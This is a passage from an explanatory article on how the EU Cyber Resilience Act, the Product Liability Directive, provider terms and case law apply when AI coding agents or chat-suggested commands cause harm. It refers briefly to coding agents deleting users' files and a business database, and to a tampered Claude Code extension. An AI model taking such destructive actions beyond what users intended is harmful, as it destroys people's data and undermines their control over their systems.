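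OWASP's guidance is aimed more directly at programmers. Its December 2025 list of the ten main risks for agent applications has a separate category for unexpected code execution. Like the other guidance, it is voluntary unless an employer, contract or law makes it compulsory.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, turns some of this advice into legal duties for companies that supply software commercially in the EU. It covers software that connects to a device or network, which includes clients such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. It also covers remote processing that the maker designed and the product needs to work. That could include the model itself if one company makes both the model and the client, though this reading is untested.

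Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the duty to report security problems started on September 11, 2026. A company that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more details within 72. The same deadlines apply to severe incidents, including those that put malicious code on users' systems. The altered Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace seven weeks after the duty began and looks like an incident of that type.

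The main duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act start on December 11, 2027. Companies will have to supply products with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities. They will also have to fix flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. The highest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

These duties could force companies to defend some of their current choices. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, is off by default. Because the Act ties its requirements to a risk assessment, Anthropic could argue that an automatic reviewer is enough protection. Google could also use its argument about Antigravity as a legal defense. Under the Act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an attacker could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", so a company that considers an attack impractical might conclude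 that it can keep selling the product unpatched.

The Act exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source projects for business use have lighter duties and don't face fines. Codex's client is open source, but OpenAI offers it as part of a paid service, so the exemption probably doesn't apply to it.

A command in a chat answer isn't a product put on the market. But a company that puts generated code into an application it sells has the same duties as if its own staff had written the code. According to Lawfare, it is only a matter of time before such code reaches widely distributed applications.

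### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU also revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive lets individuals claim compensation for harm from defective products, and it explicitly treats software as a product. It applies only to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, so it doesn't cover the deletions described earlier.

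The directive covers the loss of data that people don't use professionally. In the disk-cleaning example, someone who loses ten years of family photographs to a commercial coding agent could therefore have a claim, though they may have no loss to claim for if they can restore the photographs from a backup at no cost. PocketOS couldn't have claimed even under the new rules, because only individuals can claim and its database was for business use.

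Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, the user would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect, and according to the directive's preamble, a warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe. But deleting a folder after a vague request might not count as a defect if the user approved the command. The court can also reduce the compensation if the user was partly at fault, for instance by turning off the protections.

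Users could find it difficult to prove their case, but the directive allows courts to order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is too technically complex for the user to prove fully, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when that seems likely.

A claim over copied code is weaker. According to the preamble, information isn't a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". A chatbot is software, so a user might argue that the chatbot itself was defective because it gave a destructive command. The company could answer that the user's complaint is about the text. Much of this argument doesn't apply to a coding agent, because its client software carries out the deletion itself.

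The directive also exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it is liable for defects. Whether the exemption covers a free open-weight model may depend on how its maker earns money from it and whether a court regards the model file as open-source software.

### Terms of service and court cases

Providers' terms put most of the loss on the user. Under their standard consumer terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic provided their services "as is" and capped their liability to users. OpenAI's cap was the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic's was the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous six. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic, often far less than professional data recovery costs.

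Under the new directive, a company can't use its terms to exclude or limit liability for claims the directive covers. The directive doesn't protect business customers in this way, so they have to negotiate better terms or buy insurance. Open-weight models usually come with even less protection. For example, DeepSeek released V3.2 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that disclaims all liability.

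There is little case law on agents that damage files. A small Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, offers some guidance on harm to third parties. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information from its website's chatbot and rejected its suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. By the same reasoning, a car-rental customer who lost a booking would seek compensation from the rental firm. The ruling doesn't settle whether the firm could then recover its costs from PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic, which would depend largely on their contracts.

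### Which rules reach copied code and open-weight models

Most of these rules apply to a company's product or to an employer's machine, which leaves gaps when someone copies a command from a chat or runs a model without a provider:

| Rule | Who must act | Can anyone check? | Copied commands | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked client settings | Employer | Yes, on each machine | No | Only if the client applies the policy |
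| List of approved tools | Employer and staff | Partly, from installed software and network records | Only by blocking the chat service | Yes, but offline use is harder to detect |
| Endpoint monitoring | Employer | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the code runs in a virtual machine |
| Working norms | User | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Official guidance on agents | Designers, vendors and organisations | Only partly, because reliable tests are lacking | Barely | Yes, when an agent uses one |
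| Cyber Resilience Act | Commercial supplier | Yes, by national authorities | Only when part of a product | Probably, if supplied commercially |
| Product Liability Directive | Commercial supplier | Only in court, after a loss | Uncertain | Uncertain |

An employee who pastes a destructive command can still benefit from the company's monitoring and backups. Someone at home who runs a free model in a free client has neither unless they set them up, and may have no commercial supplier to claim against. A backup on a disconnected drive would protect that person better than any of the legal rules.
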